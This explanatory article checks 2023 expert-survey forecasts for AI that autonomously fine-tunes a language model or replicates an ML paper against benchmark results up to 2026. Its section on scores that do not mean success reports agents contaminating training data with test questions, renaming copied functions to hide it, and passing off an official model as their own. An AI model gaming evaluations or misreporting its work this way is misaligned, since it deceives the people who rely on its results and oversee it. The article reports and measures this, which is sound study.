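# AI researchers' 2023 forecasts for AI that fine-tunes a language model or replicates a machine learning paper, checked against results to 2026

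## What the 2023 survey asked and what the researchers forecast

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a questionnaire that 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it after earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022. Among other things, the researchers estimated when AI would become able to do each of 39 tasks. Two of those tasks are part of everyday AI research. One is fine-tuning a large language model (LLM), which means training an existing model further on chosen data. The other is replicating a machine learning paper, which means obtaining a published study's results again. In both cases the AI has to work without human help once it has its instructions.

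The combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model autonomously by about 2028 and replicate a machine learning paper autonomously by about 2035. Neither date has arrived, so a check in late 2026 has to ask whether AI can already do either task, and how surprising that would be given what the researchers said. Both answers depend on how AI Impacts worded the tasks and how it combined hundreds of individual forecasts into one date for each task.

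### Who answered

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It reached 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so the forecast date for each task is based on about 250 answers.

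A 15% response rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size, but the people who responded may differ from those who did not. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of the two groups in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal version of the results, and found no bias large enough to change the results much. However, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The questions concern what the best-funded labs could do, which industry researchers are more likely to know, but it is unknown whether they would have given earlier dates.

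### The wording of the two tasks

For fine-tuning, the AI has to "download and finetune an existing open source LLM" after a one-sentence description of the task and "without more input from humans". The result "must improve the performance of the LLM on some predetermined benchmark metric", which means raising its score on a standard test chosen in advance. This is a low bar, since the wording sets no minimum gain and requires no comparison with a human engineer. It also doesn't specify where the training data comes from or how much computing power the AI may use.

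In the replication task, the AI receives a study from a leading machine learning conference and has to "replicate the study without more input from humans", to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers re-examine published papers. "A study" could mean any study a judge might pick, a typical one, or one that happens to suit the AI. AI Impacts' theorem-proving task requires AI to succeed "routinely", but the fine-tuning and replication tasks include no such requirement, so read literally, one clean success would be enough for either. That seems too generous for replication, since some papers are far easier to replicate than others. A fair judge would probably want success on papers that the AI's developers did not choose.

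Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", which AI Impacts defined as meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...". They had to ignore whether any lab would want to. Public results can show that a task is feasible, but they can't show that it is infeasible, because outsiders can't see what a leading lab could do with a year of effort and its unreleased models. They see only what labs publish and what independent researchers build with the models they can get. If a university team gets an AI to fine-tune a model unaided, a leading lab could have done it too, but a leading lab might also succeed where the university team fails.

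Under this definition, if a lab takes eight months to build a working system, the task was already feasible on the day the lab started. So a public demonstration will tend to come later than the date the respondents were trying to guess.

### From 250 answers to one date

Grace and colleagues report at least a 50% chance that fine-tuning would be feasible by 2028, and AI Impacts described the same result as "within five years". In the January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed replication, at 12 years, among six tasks that respondents expected to take more than a decade. Twelve years from October 2023 is late 2035. Both tasks were new to the survey in 2023, so there are no earlier forecasts to show whether opinion was changing.

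No respondent need have given either date. Each one supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 6 and 90% within 20. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to the three points, showing the probability that the task would be feasible by each future year. The curves came from the gamma family, which start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers fix a gamma curve: its shape and how far it stretches in time. Finally AI Impacts averaged the curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the probabilities that n respondents' curves give for t years ahead, the combined forecast is

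F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the date that people usually quote is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging dates, and the difference is large when people disagree. For example, suppose two respondents, Ana and Ben, have exponential curves (the simplest kind of gamma curve). Ana's curve reaches 50% after 3 years and Ben's after 20.

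| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 69% | 16% | 42% |
| 6.8 | 79% | 21% | 50% |
| 11.5 | 93% | 33% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 75% |

The midpoint of Ana's and Ben's dates is 11.5 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% at about 6.8 years. Ana's probability rises quickly, which raises the average early on. Once she is nearly certain, further increases in the average come mostly from Ben's probability. The averaged curve passes 25% at 2.4 years and 75% at about 20.5 years. Much of that spread comes from the disagreement between Ana and Ben, which readers can't see when only a single year is quoted.

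Averaging the dates themselves would be misleading because some respondents wrote "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data in a report for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). In its table of raw answers, the median forecast for when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every human job was 70 years, while the mean was roughly 784,000 years.

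Adamczewski also tested whether the gamma curves distort the result. They distort some individual answers, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that hit all three points exactly, though, the combined forecasts for human-level AI hardly changed. The choice of average matters more. Adamczewski compared the mean of the curves with their median on six questions about human-level AI and whole occupations, and each time the mean was higher in the early years and lower in the late ones. If the fine-tuning and replication answers follow the same pattern, the combined forecast's probabilities for the first few years depend heavily on a minority who expected success soon, and are higher than a typical respondent would have given.

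Adamczewski advises against quoting only the 50% year. Giving two points on the curve, such as the years at which it reaches 20% and 80%, shows that the forecast spreads its probability over many years. Grace and colleagues chart the years at which each task reaches 25% and 75% but don't print the numbers. They published the anonymised answers online, and Adamczewski's code is open, so anyone can compute the full curve.

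### Two ways of asking

Half of the respondents got the question in a fixed-probabilities form and said how many years it would take until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got a fixed-years form and gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms measure the same belief, so they should produce the same curve. But for human-level AI, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities form and 34 in the fixed-years form. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and gave the two equal weight.

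The effect is less consistent for individual tasks. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines ten tasks from the 2016 round. The fixed-years form gave later dates for five of them, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. The difference could be large. For example, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years when they chose the year, but a 27.5% chance when they chose the probability.

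The fixed-years group was not asked about any date less than ten years away, so their forecasts for 2028 come from the shape of the curve fitted to their answers. A small change in one answer can change the five-year figure a lot. This is an inference from how the questions work; Grace and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose a respondent gives fine-tuning an 80% chance within ten years. If the same person gives 96% for twenty years, a gamma curve through those points gives 55% at five years. If the person gives 99%, the curve gives 37%. The five-year figure therefore depends heavily on the difference between 96% and 99%, which few people have a considered view on.

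The 12-year figure for replication is more reliable, because it lies between two dates that the fixed-years group did answer about. The 2028 estimate is therefore less reliable than the 2035 one, even though it is nearer.

### Scoring a forecast that is a curve

A forecast of "50% by 2028" puts half of its probability on dates up to 2028. The forecasters considered it quite possible that AI would be able to fine-tune a model in 2025, or not until 2032, so neither outcome would prove them wrong. Either would disprove a forecast of "in 2028". To score a probability forecast, one picks a date and compares the probability that the curve gave to the event by then with what happened. The date should be chosen without regard to the result, because scoring the forecast just after a breakthrough makes it look worse than it was.

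The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 40% scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if the event happens and (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Drawing an exponential curve through each task's 50% date gives a rough idea of the combined forecast's probabilities for the end of 2026. The exponential shape is an assumption, and the results may be off by a fair amount. By December 2026, a little over three years after the survey, the curves give fine-tuning about a 36% chance and replication about 17%. The forecast scores 0.41 on fine-tuning if that is already feasible, and 0.69 on replication if that is. The second score is bad, but events with a 17% chance happen about one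 time in six, so one of them is not enough reason to reject a forecasting method. Judging the forecasters properly takes many tasks, and even those are not independent, since a single advance in language models can make several of them feasible at once.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The 2016 round had 32 tasks of this kind, and Rethink Priorities scored the forecasts for them in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows up to a year of work, the scoring covered what respondents had expected within five and a half years. It used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities form and rounded down, so if respondents had put 10% at three years and 50% at ten, the forecast counted as 10%. The scoring also required judgments about which tasks AI had publicly accomplished, and some were close. Two changed after readers objected, which raised the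 Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

In the final count, 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and the respondents had expected about 9. Their forecasts scored about 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had predicted that every task would take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had divided every predicted time by 1.5. So the respondents had the overall pace about right, but they were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew in advance that 10 tasks would succeed, and gave every task the same 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21.

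Six of the ten tasks that AI achieved counted as only 10% likely in this scoring, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty, calculated from the published table. Most of the six involve language or code, such as transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. The four tasks that respondents had rated at 50% but AI did not achieve were three video games and folding laundry. Researchers in 2016 expected progress in text and code too late, and in games and robotics too early. Fine-tuning a model and replicating a paper mostly involve reading and writing code, which is a reason to expect the 2023 dates to be too late as well, unless the researchers had corrected for the earlier error.

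Some evidence suggests that they had not. One reader replied to the Rethink Priorities post that a few months before ChatGPT's release, respondents in the 2022 round had forecast that several tasks were about five years away, and ChatGPT then accomplished them. The reader thought the good result for 2016 was luck. The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT, and they moved their dates earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks, but the average shift across all 32 was only one year.

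## Has AI fine-tuned a language model on its own?

AI agents (language models that run commands, write code and use the web over many steps) have fine-tuned open models without human help and raised those models' benchmark scores. They could do this by September 2025 at the latest, about three years before the date by which the survey forecast a 50% chance of it. The fine-tuned models usually perform worse than those a professional team makes from the same starting point, but the survey question did not require that quality.

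The table below compares two experiments from 2026 with the survey's five conditions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small open models and ten hours to improve each one on a single named test. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a larger model and six days to turn it into a general assistant.

| Condition | Rank and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
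|---|---|---|
| One-sentence task | No, about a page of goals and rules | No, a short objective plus rules and guides |
| Downloads an open model | Partly: the organisers supplied the model | Partly: the organisers supplied the model |
| Trains it | Yes | Yes |
| No more human input | Yes | Yes for training decisions, but people ran the cluster |
| Higher score on a preset benchmark | Yes, and the agent knew which one | Yes, on benchmarks hidden from the agents |

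The longer instructions matter less than they might seem to, because the survey limits what a person tells the AI about the task, not what its developers build into it. A lab could put the standing rules into the agent and let the user type one sentence. Many of the rules also make the task harder by forbidding ways of cheating. The script that Rank and colleagues supplied for measuring the score does help, because the agent doesn't have to work out how to run the test. But an agent that can write and debug a training program could probably work that out too, and downloading a model takes one command.

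### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one run. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had to improve the base version of Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Gemma-3-4B is a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and the processor, and tested the base model on 20 problems, but the model solved none. The agent searched the web for a dataset of coding exercises and wrote a training program using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It also wrote a filter to remove exercises that contained the names of HumanEval functions, so that the model would not train on the test.

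The agent's first training run, planned as two passes over 203,178 examples, was only 38% complete when it timed out after nearly six hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. When the trained model failed to load, the agent worked out that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. It then tested the model, which scored 28.7% on 150 problems. Another round of training, on 30,000 examples, raised the score to 37.3%.

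The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. The calls to Claude cost $4.62, and renting the processor for a run costs up to about $30. The agent measured its progress on the test problems and could keep whichever version did best on them, so some of the gain may be luck, but luck alone can't explain a rise from nothing to 37%.

### How large the gains are

In the full experiment, Rank and colleagues paired each of four base models, which had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover competition maths (AIME), school maths (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing (ArenaHard) and health advice (HealthBench). For each combination the agent had ten hours on one H100, a data-centre processor.

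| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untouched | 7.5% |
| Base models, shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% |
| Official instruct models | 51.1% |

The official instruct models are versions that the base models' developers trained to follow instructions. They are a high standard for comparison because their developers can use thousands of processor-hours on them. They are also general assistants, while the agents trained a separate specialized model for each test.

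The overall score is a weighted average, and the weights affect what it means. If the official models score Iᵢ on benchmark i and the base models score Bᵢ, the weight is

wᵢ = [1 / (Iᵢ − Bᵢ)] / Σⱼ [1 / (Iⱼ − Bⱼ)]

A benchmark with a small gap between the base and official models therefore gets a large weight. Each weight multiplied by its gap equals about 6.2 points, so closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds 6.2 points to the score. Closing all seven gaps adds 43.6 points, raising the score from 7.5% to 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15.7 points, or 36% of the possible 43.6.

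Over a third of Opus 4.6's total gain came from one benchmark, function calling, which tests whether a model can write a correctly formatted command for a software tool. Opus 4.6 raised the average score on it from 1.5% to 75.9%. The benchmark has a weight of 0.0746, so this contributed 0.0746 × (75.9 − 1.5) ≈ 5.5 points. On the other six benchmarks together, the agent closed only about 27% of the gap.

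Some of an agent's gain can come from correcting the form of a base model's answers rather than from adding new ability. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong form. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, they got 8.5%. Putting a few solved problems in the prompt fixes much of this without training. If function calling is left out, base models prompted this way get 17.95 points from the other six benchmarks, compared with about 17.5 for Opus 4.6 and about 17.9 for GPT-5.4, the best of the other leading agents. On those six benchmarks, the agents in the March 2026 paper did no better on average than base models given solved problems in the prompt.

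There were some real successes that the average doesn't show. With the same prompting, Gemma-3-4B scores only 0.5% on HumanEval, so the 37.3% in the logged run came from training. Prompting also hardly helps with function calling, where the base models stay at 1.7%.

Newer agents have cleared this hurdle much more convincingly. The version of *PostTrainBench* for the ICML conference in 2026 puts the best agent at 27.9%, and *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, includes a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, SmolLM3-3B. Its scores can be set beside those that Rank and colleagues got from the same base model with worked examples:

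| Benchmark | Worked examples only | GPT-5.6 Sol's training | Official instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 6.0 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| ArenaHard | 3.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| BFCL | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| GPQA | 13.2 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K | 52.9 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| HealthBench | 10.2 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval | 32.4 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Weighted score | 14.9 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The 14.9 is calculated from the individual scores with the original weights. GPT-5.6 Sol beats the prompt on all seven tests. It also closes about 79% of the gap between the untouched base model (4.5) and the official one, though creative writing is a clear exception. These results cover only one base model, SmolLM3-3B, which may be an easy case.

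The earlier agents lacked, among other things, a sound working routine. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written procedures, based on human experience, for preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. The GPT-5.4 result needs some caution because Rank and colleagues had measured the same model at 20.2% without the procedures, and the difference between the two teams' baselines is about as large as the improvement. These systems still count as AI working alone under the survey's wording, since people wrote the procedures before the task began.

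Rank and colleagues plan harder versions of PostTrainBench with new benchmarks and newer base models. Either change would alter the gaps and therefore every weight, so an overall score of 30% on a revised version would not be comparable to 30% on the original.

### When a higher score is not a success

An agent can also raise the score without improving the model. The most common way is contamination, where test questions get into the training data. In one of the runs that Rank and colleagues audited, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and in one case changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruct model as its own work instead of a model it had trained.

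To catch cheating, Rank and colleagues had another AI agent check the code from each run for use of test data or a forbidden model. A flagged run got the untouched base model's score. An audit of the agents they added later produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs.

The judge can wrongly flag a run or wrongly clear one, and it may miss a public dataset that happens to contain reworded test problems. The best evidence that the gains are real therefore comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no flagged runs. It came second with 21.6% and raised the average HumanEval score from 12.8% to 40.2%, well above the 31.5% from worked examples.

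In the paper, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's official version, but this result deserves more suspicion. The agent repeatedly trained on the benchmark's test data, which is online under the misleading label "train", and it did so with three of the four base models. The 89% should come from a run that passed the judge, since a flagged run would have received the base model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol trained SmolLM3-3B to 93.5%, against 84% for the official model, which makes it more believable that agents can beat official models on this narrow skill.

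A run can also fail unnoticed even when the agent doesn't cheat. Ding and Zhan (2026), in *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, tested four agents on delivering a fine-tuned model to a customer. The main silent failure was a training run in which every indicator looked healthy but the finished model was no better than the base model. The survey's benchmark condition guards against this, because a model that has not improved does not pass.

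### Building a general assistant

Unlike agents in PostTrainBench, those in *RSI Arena*, which began on September 29, 2026, were not told which tests they had to pass. Each agent was instructed to train the strongest model it could and warned that hidden tests and human judges would evaluate the result. The base model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. Each agent had six days, 1,000 processor-hours on a shared cluster and $300 for its own model calls.

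All ten agents produced a working assistant. NVIDIA had never trained the base model to end its answers, so every agent had to train it to do so. All of them fine-tuned on public examples of instructions and answers, and six then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Using more computing power did not always give better results. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 processor-hours, and people rated its model above two models whose agents had each used about 1,000.

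Huang and colleagues compared the results with NVIDIA's own instruct model. For each benchmark they calculated

progress = 100 × (agent's model − base) / (NVIDIA's model − base)

and took the median over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA's model led the base by more than 10 points. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained came first with 76%, and the weakest of the ten reached 32%. A median says little about the extremes. From the published scores, the Astra-trained model closed 116% of the gap on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but only about 14% on a hard maths competition.

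People also asked questions and voted for the better of two anonymous answers. NVIDIA's model was rated 1,182 and the Astra-trained model 1,161, which means NVIDIA's would win about 53% of votes between them. People tend to prefer long answers with lists and bold text, so Huang and colleagues also estimated the effect of style and removed it. After this correction the models were about level, at 1,094 for NVIDIA's and 1,095 for the Astra-trained one.

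The best agent's model came close to NVIDIA's only when NVIDIA's ran with its reasoning switched off, meaning it didn't work through problems at length before answering. NVIDIA recommends leaving reasoning on, and the agent's model is far behind when it is. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, NVIDIA's official model scores 74.7% with reasoning on and 33.3% with it off. The Astra-trained model scored 27.7%.

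In a second stage, the agents got three more days and the votes on their own models. The Astra-trained model's progress rose to 87%, and after correcting for style it was again level with NVIDIA's. Without that correction, NVIDIA's lead grew to 93 points. In an extra round between the two, NVIDIA's model won 39 of 65 contests and lost 18. This stage is weaker evidence on the fine-tuning milestone because the agents were learning from human judgments of their work.

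The agents had no instructions to make their models safe, and some trained models that were less safe than the base model. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer. The base model scored 16.9 and NVIDIA's model scored 1.0. The models that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. The Astra-trained model scored 1.2, which shows that a capable assistant can also be safe. In the second stage, the score of the model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

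Cheating seems to have been less of a problem than in PostTrainBench. The agents could not see the tests, they had to name the training job behind each model they submitted, and any submission found to involve cheating would score zero. Huang and colleagues found no training on test sets, and two agents removed benchmark questions from their data unprompted. People stepped in once, to limit how much memory jobs could reserve on the cluster, but they made no training decisions. The experiment shows that agents can fine-tune a language model on their own, but it doesn't show how reliably they can do so, because each agent ran only once and on a single base model.

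### When the milestone was met

The March 2026 paper is a clear public demonstration, but the models in it are older. In the runs by Rank and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the average HumanEval score from 12.8% to 23.0% and the average GSM8K score from 20.4% to 30.9%. Neither score is higher than the one achieved by putting worked examples in the prompt, but the survey asked only for an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did beat worked examples on HumanEval, with 37.3%.

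September 2025 is the latest possible date. Huang and colleagues list earlier agents for this kind of work, including LaMDAgent from May 2025. The survey's definition of "feasible" also allows a year of work, which moves the date back further. Anthropic had a model that could do the job in September 2025, so by the end of 2024 it was less than a year from having one. The respondents were forecasting what labs could do, whether or not anyone knew it at the time. On that reading, the task became feasible little more than a year after the survey.

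## Has AI replicated a machine learning paper on its own?

AI agents have replicated the main result of some machine learning papers without human help, usually when they had the authors' code, but they can't yet do so reliably. In a test on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, the best of four agents succeeded on 27, although the test did not include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Whether this meets the milestone depends on what counts as a replication, and the survey's standard is more lenient than it might sound.

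### What the ML Reproducibility Challenge required

The survey linked to the challenge's 2022 edition. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, by the organisers (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023), describes the rules. Participants had to reproduce a paper's central claims, but could work on only some of them if the project was complex. They could reuse the paper's code where it existed, though the organisers encouraged them to do more than run it. Each team wrote a report, and peer reviewers accepted 45 of the 74 reports for publication. Most participants were students on machine learning courses, so the standard is roughly a student project that could pass peer review.

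The organisers' account gives no limit on how far a replicated number may differ from the original. A report might even pass by showing that a paper is wrong, since the ML Reproducibility Challenge website (2026) lists a critique, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, among this year's award winners. Most AI benchmarks, by contrast, give full credit only for reproducing the published result.

The survey linked to Papers with Code, a site that matched papers with their software. Meta shut it down in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), and the domain now redirects to a Hugging Face page of popular papers. Anyone judging the milestone therefore has to rely on the organisers' account. The challenge still runs as a track of the NeurIPS conference. It may now be harder to get into, since all 16 papers in the 2026 edition had already passed review at a journal, *Transactions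 on Machine Learning Research*.

### Replicating with the authors' code

Tests of whether AI can replicate a paper differ mainly in how much of the work the paper's authors have already done. Sometimes an agent only has to rerun released code. If the authors did not release the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the agent has to train the model again. If they released no code, it has to write the whole experiment from the paper's description.

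AI agents can now usually reproduce a computational study's results by running its code, provided the code works. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests this on published studies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, after which the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. But CORE-Bench includes only studies whose code works, and the code for many papers is in worse condition. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to audit 100 random NeurIPS 2025 papers. They could retrieve code for 87 papers, but the system found the code behind every result it traced in only 8.

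*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 more typical papers, all from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the agent had to replicate the experiment needing the least computation that still supports the central claim. For example, the SharpZO paper proposes a way of adapting models that link images and text, and the agent had to get close to its 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, whatever its authors had released and a fixed allowance of processor time, and it had one attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the logs and outputs to see whether the agent had really produced the number.

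| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 44% | 27% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 12% | 15% |

The remaining 10% of papers had no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not get. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three success rates by how common each kind of paper is gives an overall rate of about 30%. This rate is probably too high for NeurIPS papers in general, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out experiments that needed more than 96 hours on an H100 processor, and the agents did worse on larger experiments.

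However, these were not the strongest models available. The other three agents used Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their results are better read as a minimum for what AI could do in September 2026. Some failures may also not have been the agents' fault. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. Nobody tried the same experiments by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be an agent's mistake, random variation or a problem in the paper.

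People also fail to replicate some papers. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Edward Raff reports trying to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code and succeeding with 162 (64%). He tried different papers from the agents and had no fixed time limit, so his rate isn't directly comparable to their 15%, but it shows that requiring a 100% success rate would be unreasonable.

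A much larger effort in the summer of 2026 had people involved throughout. Its 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the ICML 2026 conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed the agents to reproduce each paper's major claims, which is close to what the 2022 challenge required. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced and found at least one verified claim in 51%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Because participants could steer their agents, the 266 successes don't show what an agent can do alone, but they do show that coding agents can help people replicate many papers.

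Some papers may be impossible to replicate from what their authors published. SAI, which Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded, reviewed the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks and completed replications of 105, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). Only 8 had more than 80% of their claims confirmed. The reported causes included code that would not run, missing files and public models that had gone offline. This is better evidence about the papers than about AI, but an agent asked to replicate "a study" would face the same obstacles.

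### Replicating without the authors' code

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) set the baseline for replicating papers from scratch. It gave agents 20 papers that ICML 2024 had chosen for talks or special mention. The agents could search the web but could not look at the authors' code. Each had to write a program that would reproduce the paper's results. Starace and colleagues then ran the program on a fresh machine, which made it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

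Very few attempts succeed completely, so PaperBench gives marks for partial work. For each paper, Starace and colleagues worked with one of its authors to break the replication into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. The trees for the 20 papers contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. Each item checks whether the code looks correct, whether the experiment ran, or whether the result matches the paper's. Each item has a weight, and the score for each branch of the tree is the weighted average of the scores beneath it.

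Suppose a paper has a main experiment with a weight of 3 and a side experiment with a weight of 1. An agent writes correct code for both but runs only the main experiment, and the result doesn't match the paper's.

| Requirement | Weight | Main experiment | Side experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Experiment ran | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Result matches | 2 | Fail | Fail |
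| Branch score | | 50% | 25% |

The final score is (3 × 50 + 1 × 25) / 4 ≈ 44%, even though the agent has not reproduced any results. A PaperBench score therefore measures how much of the work an agent did, and an average of 44% does not mean it replicated 44% of the papers.

The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People with or working towards PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. The human result will stay relevant for longer because it suggests that a pass mark near 100% would exclude most people as well.

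Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. They compared its grades with those of human experts using the F1 score, which falls when a judge passes bad work or fails good work. The judge scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.49. It makes a fair number of mistakes on single items, but these matter less when hundreds of items are averaged, provided the mistakes aren't all too lenient or all too harsh. Salunkhe and colleagues' judge was about as accurate, with an F1 of 0.82 on whether a whole replication had succeeded.

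PaperBench also has a cheaper version called Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the experiments and the judge only reads the code. Code that looks right can still crash or give the wrong answer when run. The 93.0% reported for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is a Code-Dev score from a different judge, so it should not be compared with the 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 43.4% on Code-Dev, and its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. Starace and colleagues fitted a formula to o1's results that would convert 93% on Code-Dev to about 47% on the full test, but a formula based on one old model is a poor guide to a new one.

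Newer models do much more of the work but still rarely finish it. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a set of 93 reproduction tasks from several sciences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available marks on average but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. Its results varied with the subject and may not carry over to machine learning papers, since agents are more familiar with that field. But they make it less likely that *RECLAIM*'s low success rates are due only to its weaker models.

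### One figure in one hour

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks drawn from 100 papers and quick enough to use for training an agent. In each task, the agent sees a paper with one results figure blacked out and has one hour to recreate the figure, using a seventh of a data-centre processor. If the full experiment would exceed those limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version.

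They then trained Faraday, an agent built on a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday decides what to test and delegates much of the coding to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. On 73% of the machine learning tasks, an AI judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. Faraday had trained on those tasks, but it also beat both models on 60% of 68 tasks from other sciences, which it had not seen before.

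These are relative scores, so they don't show how many figures any agent replicated. The judge's rankings also matched those of human experts only weakly, with a correlation of 0.19 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation between two experts was itself only 0.30. Falck and colleagues had picked cases on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases could be higher. In a separate comparison of 41 attempts where the judge strongly preferred Faraday, people preferred it to both rivals in 29. The result still suggests that training on replication itself helps.

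### How replications go wrong

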